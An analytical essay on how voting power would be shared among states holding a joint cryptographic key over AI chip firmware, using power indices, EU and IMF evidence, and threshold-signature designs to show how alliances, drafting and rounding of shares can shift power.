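But it would be hard to persuade the United States to accept a key that gives India and China the most power and the United States only as much as Japan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a very different distribution of power for a treaty that would halt dangerous AI development. Its executive council would at first have only two members, the United States and China. The council would decide by consensus, so each state would have a swing probability of 1/2 over its decisions. Either state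 could also veto the decisions of a separate technical body meant to act quickly. The council could invite other countries to its discussions, but India, the EU and Japan would have no votes, and so no power at any threshold.

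## Do the results hold when states sign with their allies?

The power figures so far assume that each state decides for itself, but the United States is a military ally of Japan and of most EU countries. Suppose again that India, China, the EU, the United States and Japan share a key, with square-root weights and a two-thirds threshold. If they all decide independently, India and China have the most power, with swing probabilities of 7/16 each. If the EU, the United States and Japan always sign together, they have about 40 per cent of the votes and a joint veto, and they can pass a ruleset with the support of either India or China. The bloc's swing probability is then 3/4, and India's and China's are 1/4 each.

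Rivalries also affect the holders' power. If India and China never signed the same ruleset, each would need all three other holders to sign with it to pass a ruleset. The EU, the United States and Japan would then each have a veto in practice, even if they were not allies.

### The dispute over power indices

The Banzhaf index counts every coalition equally, and the Shapley–Shubik index counts every signing order equally. Garrett and Tsebelis (1999), in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?*, rejected both. They argued that the indices either ignore governments' policy preferences or include them in ways that produce unstable and misleading results. They also argued that no index can represent the strategy involved in a legislative procedure, especially the advantage of setting the agenda. They wanted researchers to use non-cooperative game theory instead,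 which models each player's choices step by step.

Kleinowski (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, shows that treating coalitions equally can look strange, because it implies that the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, is as likely to propose a law that every government opposes as one that every government supports. According to Kleinowski, Garrett and Tsebelis also argued that the indices overestimate the power of states with extreme positions and underestimate the power of those in the middle.

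Albert (2003), in *The Voting Power Approach*, attacked the assumption that members vote randomly and independently. Leech (2003), in *The Utility of the Voting Power Approach*, quotes him as calling the approach "completely ambiguous" between political science and political philosophy. Leech replies that there are two kinds of index, with different purposes. One measures the power that the rules alone give each member. The other would measure actual influence, taking alliances and interests into account, but researchers have done much less work on it.

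Leech thinks only the first kind should guide the choice of voting weights. Otherwise, France might receive fewer votes because it tends to side with Germany, and Britain more because it is independent-minded. Such weights would seem arbitrary and would give no guidance on how many votes a new member should have.

He also denies that the indices depend on random voting. Because every member has the right to vote either way, an assessment of the rules can count all the combinations of votes. This is a good reason to count them, but negotiators who want to know how often their state will matter still have to decide how likely each combination is.

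Defenders of power indices had argued that the indices suit the design of institutions under uncertainty. In *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices* (1999), Garrett and Tsebelis object that these defenders model uncertainty by treating all outcomes as equally likely. The objection has some force for a chip key, because its founders may not know which states will be allies in 2040 but can be fairly sure that some will be.

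Adding preferences to an index creates other problems. Varela and Prado-Dominguez point out that a small state with moderate views will often be on the winning side, but this shows luck more than power. They also cite a warning that an accurate model would need so much data that "everything the model could teach us must already be known".

Leech's argument is convincing for the choice of weights, because a treaty should not give a state fewer votes for having allies. It is less convincing for a government deciding whether to accept the treaty, because the other members' alliances will affect that government's power. The government can calculate its power first without alliances, and then again for each alliance that seems likely.

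### How a bloc changes everyone's power

The table uses the five holders from the previous section, who have 40, 25, 20, 10 and 5 votes, with a threshold of 67. It treats each pair of allies as a single holder.

| Who signs together | Swing probabilities | Banzhaf indices |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | A 9/16, B 5/16, C and D 3/16 each, E 1/16 | A 42.9%, B 23.8%, C and D 14.3% each, E 4.8% |
| B and C | A 1/2, the bloc 1/2, D and E 0 | A 50%, the bloc 50%, D and E 0 |
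| A and B | the bloc 7/8, C, D and E 1/8 each | the bloc 70%, C, D and E 10% each |
| C and D | A 5/8, the bloc 3/8, B and E 1/8 each | A 50%, the bloc 30%, B and E 10% each |

If B and C always sign together, they have 45 votes and a joint veto. A already had a veto, and the 85 votes of A, B and C are enough to pass a ruleset. D and E therefore lose all their power, although their votes and the threshold have not changed.

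If A and B sign together, they have 65 votes and need two more. Any one of C, D and E can supply those two votes, so E has as much power as C and twice as much as it had without the alliance. C and D each lose a third of their power.

B loses the most if C and D become allies. Together they have 30 votes, enough to pass a ruleset with A. B has only 25, so it needs E as well as A. B's swing probability falls from 5/16 to 1/8, the same as E's. B's negotiators should therefore care as much about whether C and D are allies as about a few votes more or less in the treaty.

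Some of the earlier results hold whatever alliances other states form. A state with a veto keeps it, because no group of the others can reach the threshold. A powerless state stays powerless, because a bloc only removes some of the coalitions and the state was not critical in any of them. But alliances can create new vetoes and new powerless holders, so a draft key that passes the checks on vetoes and powerlessness should go through them again with each likely pair of allies treated as one holder.

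### How much power does each ally have?

Treating B and C as one holder doesn't show how much influence each has over the bloc. The game theorist Guillermo Owen extended the Shapley–Shubik index in 1977 to measure this. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (Mascareñas-Pazos, Lorenzo-Freire and Alonso-Meijide, 2025) describes his method as two levels of bargaining, in which the blocs first bargain with each other and the members of each bloc then divide its power according to what they could achieve with the other blocs if their partners stayed out.

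Owen's method counts only the signing orders in which allies sign one directly after the other. Five holders can sign in 120 orders, and B and C are next to each other in 48 of them. B is pivotal in 14 of the 48 and C in ten. B is pivotal more often because it needs fewer votes from the other holders. For example, if A and E have already signed, B's votes bring the total to 70, while C's bring it only to 65.

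| Holder | No alliance | B and C allied | A and B allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 53.3% | 50.0% | 54.2% |
| B | 20.0% | 29.2% | 20.8% |
| C | 11.7% | 20.8% | 8.3% |
| D | 11.7% | 0 | 8.3% |
| E | 3.3% | 0 | 8.3% |

B gains much more from an alliance with C than from one with A. C also gains, so D and E should take seriously the possibility that B and C will ally before they accept a threshold of 67.

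The International Monetary Fund has formal blocs. Its Executive Board, which makes day-to-day decisions, has 25 directors. Some represent a single country, while others represent a group of countries, called a constituency, and must cast all the group's votes together. Leech studied the constituencies in 2003, assuming that each decides by simple majority. In those led by Canada, Brazil, India, Italy and Switzerland, one country had more than half of the votes and so decided alone.

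Another constituency contained Spain, Mexico, Venezuela and five Central American countries. Any two of Spain, Mexico and Venezuela had a majority, but no one of them had a majority even with all five smaller members, so those five had no power. In the Nordic and Baltic constituency, Estonia's 902 votes out of 76,276 could never change the result either.

Mascareñas-Pazos and colleagues applied Owen's approach to the constituencies of March 2025. They combined it with the Felsenthal index, which counts only the winning coalitions with the fewest members and divides power equally within each. If all countries vote separately under simple majority rule, 77 of the 188 in the study score above zero on this index, compared with only 38 if they vote through their constituencies. A country that scores zero may still be critical in larger coalitions, so it is not necessarily powerless in the sense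 used here.

France and the United Kingdom lose power when the constituencies form, even though each has its own director. Spain, Mexico, Colombia and Guatemala rise into the top ten. Guatemala ranks only 83rd by votes, and Leech found it powerless in its constituency in 2003. Venezuela, then one of the constituency's three large members, is missing from the 2025 study because the IMF has paused its dealings with the country. A small state's power inside a bloc can depend heavily on which other states belong to it.

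Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states form a single approver, which raises the same problem. The approver might be able to veto any ruleset while some of its members have no power over whether it signs. Those members would need to negotiate the approver's internal voting rule as carefully as the treaty.

### Weighting coalitions by how likely they are

Allies do not always sign together, and some researchers have tried to allow for looser ties. Aleskerov and colleagues gave more weight to coalitions of IMF members that were close to each other geographically, politically or economically, and later used trade between countries as a measure of closeness. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* reports that, for decisions that need 85 per cent of the votes, their method ranked the Netherlands' constituency above the United States, even though only the latter can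 block those decisions alone. States negotiating a chip key would have good reason to distrust an index that ranks a member with a veto below one without.

Kleinowski instead excludes coalitions that he considers unrealistic. He assumes that the Commission drafts its proposals with the governments' views in mind, so at least 55 per cent of EU states support each one and no more than two large states oppose it. He checked the first assumption against 105 proposals that the Commission withdrew or that stalled between 2009 and 2017. Only seven lacked the support of most states, and four of those concerned the status of Gibraltar.

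The evidence for Kleinowski's second assumption is weaker. He found no case between 2009 and 2022 in which the Council adopted a law by qualified majority against three large states. But under that voting rule, three large states can easily assemble a blocking minority, which largely explains why no such law passed. Adopted laws cannot show how often three large states opposed a proposal.

His model changes no state's Banzhaf index by more than 1.35 per cent, and no state's Coleman power to prevent action by more than 2.12 per cent. These small changes offer limited reassurance, because nearly all the excluded coalitions can block a proposal but not pass one, and both measures are calculated from the winning coalitions. Coleman's power to initiate action, which also depends on the number of losing coalitions, rises sharply for the seven largest states.

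The number of minimal blocking coalitions, which could no longer block if any member left, falls from 3,586,950 to 245,346. All but seven of the 331 with only four members include Germany, so opponents of a proposal that Germany supports will usually need at least five states to block it. Petróczy and Csató report that a later study by Kleinowski found that the United Kingdom's departure had made it much easier for the seven most populous members to form blocking coalitions.

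Founders of a chip key could use this method without adopting Kleinowski's assumptions. They could list the smallest groups able to block a ruleset, then remove those whose members would almost never act together. For a key with five or ten holders, the list is short enough for diplomats to go through by hand.

### Who writes the ruleset?

A power index starts with a finished proposal, so it doesn't measure the influence of whoever wrote it. Kleinowski cites research finding that, on average, almost two-thirds of the text of an EU law is written before the Council negotiates. For a chip key, the drafter would write the firmware, which the other holders could then accept or refuse.

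*Strategic vs. Non-strategic Voting Power in the EU Council of Ministers* (Napel and Widgrén, 2011) models this advantage for the EU's consultation procedure, which now applies mainly to competition law. The Commission makes a proposal, which the Council can accept by qualified majority, amend by unanimous vote, or reject, leaving the existing law in place. The model places every possible law on a line, and each player wants a result as close as possible to its preferred point.

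Suppose states are choosing how strict their chip rules should be, on a scale from 0 (strictest) to 100 (most permissive). The current ruleset is at 80, and the state whose signature would meet the threshold prefers 50. It will accept anything from 20 to 80, because every point in that range is at least as close to 50 as the current rules are. A drafter that prefers 30 can therefore propose 30, but one that prefers 10 has to settle for 20.

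If the drafter gets 30, the pivotal state has had no influence on the result, because it would have accepted 30 even if it had preferred 48 or 52. Both power indices still count its vote as pivotal. If the drafter wants 10, the pivotal state's preference matters. If that state preferred 51 instead of 50, it would accept nothing below 22, and the drafter would have to move two points.

Napel and Widgrén count a player as powerful when a small change in its preferred point would change the result. They simulated a billion sets of randomly chosen preferences and existing laws under both EU voting rules, first with a Commission whose views were independent of the Council's, and then with one that shared the view of the government in the middle of the range. The table shows how often each player determined the result:

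| | Nice, independent Commission | Lisbon, independent Commission | Nice, Commission shares the middle view | Lisbon, Commission shares the middle view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | 16.9% | 27.4% | 19.5% | 45.8% |
| A member state | 29.8% | 29.4% | 35.4% | 24.8% |
| Nobody, because the existing law stays | 53.3% | 43.2% | 45.0% | 29.5% |

In this model, the Commission gained the most from the move from the Nice rules to the Lisbon rules, even though the rise in every state's swing probability suggests that all the governments gained influence. Lower thresholds make it easier to change the law, but they also make it easier for the Commission, as drafter, to get exactly what it wants. Coleman's decisiveness is misleading here because it measures how easily the Council can act, not whose policy it adopts.

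Member states' relative power depends on the Commission's views. With an independent Commission, the Shapley–Shubik index is a good approximation, with an error of less than 1 per cent for every state under the Lisbon rules. If the Commission shares the middle view, the index overstates Malta's relative power under the same rules by a factor of about 2.7 and understates Germany's by about 13 per cent. Small states are usually pivotal when their preferences are near the middle. The pivotal state will then accept a wide range of proposals, and a moderate drafter can choose its favourite from them.

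The model reduces each decision to a single scale, assumes that everyone knows everyone else's preferences, and leaves out deals across several issues. It also gives the drafter no vote, although the drafter of a chip ruleset might well be one of the holders.

Even so, a drafter of chip rules could have a stronger position than the Commission. If the current rules are about to expire and the holders cannot agree on an extension, rejecting the drafter's text would leave the chips locked instead of keeping the current rules in force. The pivotal state in the example might then accept 5 or even 0, which it would have refused if it could have kept the current rules.

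A low threshold for extensions, such as the 34 votes discussed in the previous section, would protect the other holders from this pressure, because they could refuse a bad draft and keep the current rules. It would also help if several states could write and test firmware. The holders of a chip key could adopt a rival text with the same number of votes as the original, whereas the Council needs unanimity to amend a proposal. But that right is of little use if only one government or manufacturer has engineers who can produce a working version.

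### Do states with more voting power get more?

Researchers cannot observe power directly, so they measure a benefit that it might bring. Kauppi and Widgrén (2004), in *What determines EU decision making?*, used each member's share of EU spending. They compared these shares from 1976 to 2001 with members' voting power and with their needs, which they included because the EU says it distributes money according to principles of solidarity. Voting power accounted for at least 60 per cent of the spending. The figure rose to as much as 90 per cent with indices that allowed for correlated preferences and cooperation between states.

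The result supports both sides of the dispute. Power indices seem to explain something important about the EU, as their defenders say, but they explain more when they include the alliances that critics say they leave out.

*Budget Allocation in an Expanding EU* (Widgrén, 2006) used voting power to predict that the ten members that joined the EU in 2004 would cost the budget about 20 billion euros. The prediction for 2005 was wrong by more than 15 billion. Widgrén argues that the model predicts long-term payments, and that payments to the new members were already rising towards the predicted level. The older members had also fixed the budget plan for 2000 to 2006 before the new ones joined. If talks on the next plan had failed, something like the old one would have continued, which weakened the new members' bargaining position.

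These explanations are reasonable, but Widgrén offered them after the prediction had failed. They also suggest that a vote is worth less to a state that joins after others have written the rules. A state that joined a chip key late could face the same problem if the founders could keep extending a ruleset that suited them.

Zaporozhets, García-Valiñas and Kurz (2016) extended the data to 2012 and tried other statistical models in *Key drivers of EU budget allocation*. They found that both power and needs matter, but that power has a smaller role than in earlier models. Petróczy and Csató still consider power a significant influence on the budget.

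The evidence is more relevant to dividing money than to setting chip rules. According to Widgrén, only about 20 per cent of EU spending goes to activities that benefit the whole union, and most of the rest moves money between members. The budget is therefore close to the fixed prize that the Shapley–Shubik index assumes. A safety rule for AI chips, however, applies to everyone at once, so studies of budget shares cannot show whether states with more voting power would get the rule they want.

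### Chips outside the agreement

None of these indices measures what a state could do without the other holders. A state that can design and manufacture its own AI chips could leave the agreement and keep training large models on chips that do not check the shared key. A state that depends on imported chips would have a much weaker threat to leave, even with the same number of votes.

In research on EU treaties, Varela and Prado-Dominguez describe Andrew Moravcsik's argument that only the threat of exclusion can make a large state accept a major change it dislikes. An excluded state loses the benefits of cooperation and its say in later decisions. The threat works only if exclusion would seriously hurt the state, so it would have little effect on a state with its own chip industry.

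Departures would also change the power of the states that remain. Suppose A, with 40 of the 100 votes, leaves the five-holder key. The others have 60 votes, so if the threshold stays at 67 they can never sign another ruleset. If the treaty resets the threshold to two-thirds of the remaining votes, a ruleset needs 40 votes. B then gains a veto, and its swing probability doubles from 5/16 to 5/8. However, the agreement would be weaker, because its rules would no longer apply to the chips that A makes for itself.

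A could threaten to leave unless the other holders accept changes that it cannot pass with its 40 votes. Its veto only lets it block a new ruleset, but the others might accept one they dislike to keep A in the agreement. The threat would be less credible if A still needed foreign equipment or components to make chips. Negotiators would therefore need to estimate how many advanced chips each state could produce on its own, and how soon, before relying on any table of voting power.

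## Does the cryptography carry out the agreed voting rule?

A treaty might require 67 of 100 votes for a new ruleset, but a chip enforces only the rule in its own code and keys. If engineers simplify the treaty's rule to make it easier to build, states can gain or lose power without anyone changing the treaty. How likely this is depends on whether the chip checks a separate signature from each state or a single signature that the states produce together.

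### Separate signatures

In the first design, each state creates its own private key, and the chip stores a list of public keys and the number of votes each carries. The program that Petrie and Aarne give for signed firmware updates counts valid signers. To handle unequal votes, it would instead add up the valid signers' votes and approve the update once the total reached the threshold. Petrie and Aarne allow for more complex logic, so the treaty's rule could go into the program unchanged.

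*Differential Trust* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more compact version for digital credentials. It combines the issuers' signatures into one and adds a proof that the signers' total weight exceeds a threshold. Each issuer needs only one set of keys, whatever its weight, and the weights can change between periods. A chip designer who borrowed the method would have to set the threshold to 66 to carry out a 67-vote rule, because the total weight has to exceed the threshold.

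### Shares of a single key

In the second design, called a threshold signature, the chip stores one public key and checks one signature, just as it would for a manufacturer's update. The holders have only shares of the private key. Adi Shamir's 1979 method, the best known for making such shares, hides a secret number in a curve. For a threshold of two, the curve is a straight line, the secret is its height at zero, and each holder receives one other point on it. One point reveals nothing about the secret, because a line through it could have any height at zero, but two points determine the line. A threshold of *k* needs a polynomial of degree *k* − 1. To sign, each holder computes part of the signature from its own share, so nobody has to reassemble the key.

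In cryptography, the *access structure* is the list of sets of key holders that can recover a secret or sign. Hameed and Slinko (2013), in *A Characterization of Ideal Weighted Secret Sharing Schemes*, point out that every access structure is a simple game. Its winning coalitions are the sets of holders that can sign.

A veto holder therefore has an indispensable share. Schillinger and Schindelhauer (2019), in *Crucial and Redundant Shares and Compartments in Secret Sharing*, call such a share "crucial" and show how to create one. The dealer, who creates the shares, gives the veto holder a random number *R* and divides *S* + *R* among the others, instead of the secret *S*. The others can recover only the sum, and they need *R* to get *S* from it.

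A powerless holder's share is redundant in the everyday sense, because any set of holders that can sign with it can also sign without it. Schillinger and Schindelhauer instead call a group of shares redundant when only the first one counts. Two ministries of the same government could hold such shares as backups without giving their state a second vote.

A shared key has two weaknesses that separate signatures avoid. First, unless the holders generate the key jointly, a dealer has to create it, and a dealer who keeps a copy can sign alone. Second, if the dealer divides the same key again after the voting weights change, the old shares still work. A state that had lost votes would have a reason to keep its old shares, so the chips would need a new public key after each change.

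### The cost of unequal weights

The simplest way to give a holder more weight is to give it several equal shares. A state with 40 votes would hold 40 shares of a key split into 100, and any 67 shares would be enough to sign. Li and colleagues list the drawbacks of a closely related approach, in which each issuer holds one key per unit of weight. Signing work grows with the total weight, any change in the weights requires new keys, and holders have more keys to protect. The square-root weights for the 27-member EU would need 95,921 shares.

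In early December 2026, the US government, followed by Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI, announced weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. The weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum signature standard, and researchers were already developing threshold versions of it. These new schemes handle extra shares particularly poorly. The method in Niot (2025), *Efficient Threshold ML-DSA up to 6 parties*, can accommodate five states with one share each, but not 100 shares. *TALUS* (2026) reports that schemes need many rounds of messages per signature to support more than a handful of parties.

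Weighted secret sharing avoids the extra shares by giving holders shares of different lengths. *Verifiable Weighted Secret Sharing* (Shehata, Han and Thyagarajan, 2025) builds on a method that hides the secret in a very large number. Each holder is assigned a prime and receives the remainder when the large number is divided by that prime. A holder with more weight has a longer prime, so its remainder contains more information. Enough remainders together determine the number. Shehata and colleagues add a proof that the dealer calculated the shares correctly, and estimate that their scheme could cut the data sent by up to a factor of 20 in a test case based on Ethereum.

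This method has two thresholds. Coalitions above the upper one can recover the secret, those below the lower one learn nothing about it, and the method guarantees nothing about those in between. This gap need not matter for a small key. In the previous sections' key with 40, 25, 20, 10 and 5 votes, the largest losing coalition has 65 votes and the smallest winning one has 70. The gap could fit between those two totals if each vote were worth a little over 50 bits, which would make the largest holder's share about 2,100 bits long. In a body with hundreds of members, some coalitions would almost certainly fall inside the gap.

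### Blunt access structures

Another approach is to replace large weights with small whole numbers. Tonkikh and Freitas (2023), in *Swiper*, designed an algorithm that does this for blockchains, where a participant's weight is often the money it has at stake. Each new unit, called a ticket, carries one share. In one version, any group with less than a third of the weight must receive less than half of the tickets. For *n* participants, the number of tickets is at most about 4*n*/3, however large the weights are. On the Algorand blockchain, which had 42,920 participants and a total weight of 9.7 billion, Swiper needed 293 tickets.

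The result is what Tonkikh and Freitas call a *blunt* access structure. As long as the total weight of dishonest participants stays within an assumed limit, they cannot sign by themselves, and the honest participants can always sign without them. The structure does not specify which groups containing both honest and dishonest participants can sign. Those guarantees are enough for many blockchain protocols, but voting power depends on exactly which coalitions win.

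With the five-holder key, a blunt structure can depart far from the treaty. Suppose the designers assume that dishonest holders have less than a third of the votes. A single ticket, held by A, then meets both guarantees. A has 40 votes, so it is honest by assumption, and no dishonest group can sign without it. But A could then sign any ruleset alone, although the treaty requires 67 votes. Three tickets, one each for A, B and C, would also meet the guarantees. Any two of those states could then sign, so B and C could overrule A with 45 votes, and D and E would have no power.

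Tonkikh and Freitas offer a way to restore the exact threshold. Holders first announce their votes, and honest holders use their shares only after they have seen enough weight in favour. This might work for a blockchain on which most participants run the standard software. It is a poor safeguard for a chip key, because A would have to choose not to use a key that it could use alone. Tonkikh and Freitas also warn that properties that depend on participants' weights may not hold after the conversion.

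Some post-quantum schemes leave a similar gap even when all parties have equal weight. In a 60-party scheme from *LaTSEC* (Arzaki, Esgin and colleagues, 2026), no six parties can forge a signature, and a random group of 46 can sign with a probability of at least 99 per cent. The scheme doesn't guarantee that groups of seven to 45 can sign, or that they can't.

### How rounding changes the five-holder key

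Engineers might also divide the votes by ten and round to the nearest whole number, with halves rounded up. The weights 40, 25, 20, 10 and 5 then become 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 shares. Two-thirds of 11 shares is 7.33, so a signature needs eight.

| Holder | Votes | Shares | Swings under the treaty | Swings with the shares | Banzhaf index under the treaty | Banzhaf index with the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
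| A | 40 | 4 | 9 | 8 | 42.9% | 40% |
| B | 25 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 23.8% | 30% |
| C | 20 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 14.3% | 10% |
| D | 10 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 14.3% | 10% |
| E | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4.8% | 10% |

All these changes come from one coalition. A, C and D have 70 votes, which is enough under the treaty, but their seven shares are too few to sign. If B refuses to sign, A now needs E as well as C and D, which doubles E's swings. A, C and D could therefore adopt a legally valid ruleset that no chip would accept.

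Lowering the threshold to seven shares would let A, C and D sign again, but it would also let A and B sign with only 65 votes. B, C, D and E also hold seven shares together, so A would lose its veto. No threshold can make these shares match the voting rule, because A, C and D together hold as many shares as A and B.

The direction of rounding matters just as much. Petrie and Aarne's sample program is written in Python, which by default rounds halves to the nearest even number. It would round 2.5 to 2 and 0.5 to 0, giving the holders 4, 2, 2, 1 and 0 shares, with a threshold of 6 out of 9. A could then sign with just B or just C, and D and E would be powerless.

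The treaty's rule can use 20 shares instead of 100. *Enumeration of weighted games with minimum and an analysis of voting power* (2013) notes that the weights behind a voting rule are never unique. Dividing every weight by five gives 8, 5, 4, 2 and 1 shares, with a threshold of 14, and leaves the rule unchanged.

The smallest set of shares that reproduces the treaty's rule exactly has 13 shares. E needs at least one share, because A and B lose on their own but win if E joins them. C and D must each have more than E, because A, C and D win together but would lose if E replaced either C or D. B must have more than C, because A, B and E win while A, C and E lose. A must have more than C and D combined, because A, B and E win while B, C, D and E lose. The smallest numbers that fit are 5, 3, 2, 2 and 1 for A to E, with a threshold of nine. Rounding to 11 shares removes only two shares but changes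 every holder's power.

It is even possible to do without weights. Schillinger and Schindelhauer describe an older method, the multiple assignment scheme, that can produce any access structure. One way to do this is to split the key into pieces that add up to the whole, with one piece for each losing coalition that would win if anyone else joined. Everyone outside that coalition gets a copy of its piece. The five-holder rule needs only four pieces:

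| Losing coalition | Who gets the piece it lacks |
|---|---|
| A+B | C, D and E |
| A+C+E | B and D |
| A+D+E | B and C |
| B+C+D+E | A |

A, B and E together have all four pieces, while A and B alone lack the first. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of holders, but this would rarely be a problem with five.

### Why a double majority needs two tests

A double majority might require more than half of the states and more than half of the votes. Suppose states A and B have ten votes each, and C, D, E, F and G have one each. A ruleset then needs at least four states and 13 of the 25 votes to pass. The coalitions A+C+D+E and B+E+F+G each meet both minimums exactly.

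Now let the two coalitions exchange members to form A+B+E and C+D+E+F+G. Both new coalitions lose, because the first has 21 votes but only three states, and the second has five states but only five votes. If a single set of shares could express the rule, both original coalitions would have enough shares and both new ones too few. But exchanging members cannot change the combined number of shares, so no such set exists. Hameed and Slinko cite a theorem that a rule can be written with weights and one threshold if no such exchange, among any number of winning coalitions, leaves them all losing.

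Some rules with two conditions do pass this test. The UN Security Council needs the support of all five permanent members and at least nine of its 15 members. Hameed and Slinko show that this is the same as giving each permanent member seven votes and every other member one, with a threshold of 39. The earlier six-state key, which required 75 votes and at least five signers, could use seven shares with a threshold of six, with two shares for the largest state and one for each of the others.

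With separate signatures, a true double majority is easy to program. The chip counts the signers, adds up their votes and approves the update only if both totals are high enough. With shared keys, the states could hold equal shares of one key and weighted shares of another, and the chip would require a signature from each key on the same update. Different groups of states might produce the two signatures, but the two groups combined would still satisfy both conditions.

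Mascareñas-Pazos and colleagues describe the combination of two voting rules as another simple game, but they appear to form it from the minimal winning coalitions that the two rules share. An analyst who did the same would miss A+B+C+D in the seven-state example. That coalition passes both tests only with all four members, but A and B alone would pass the vote count, so it is not minimal under that test.

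For a key with only a few holders, separate signatures are the safer choice. Most methods for reducing weights solve a problem of scale that five or ten states signing every few months would not have. Whatever design the states choose, they should recalculate the indices from the shares and code that the chips will use. Ten holders can form only 1,024 coalitions, so engineers could try each one on a test chip and compare the results with the treaty before any state agrees to its share.
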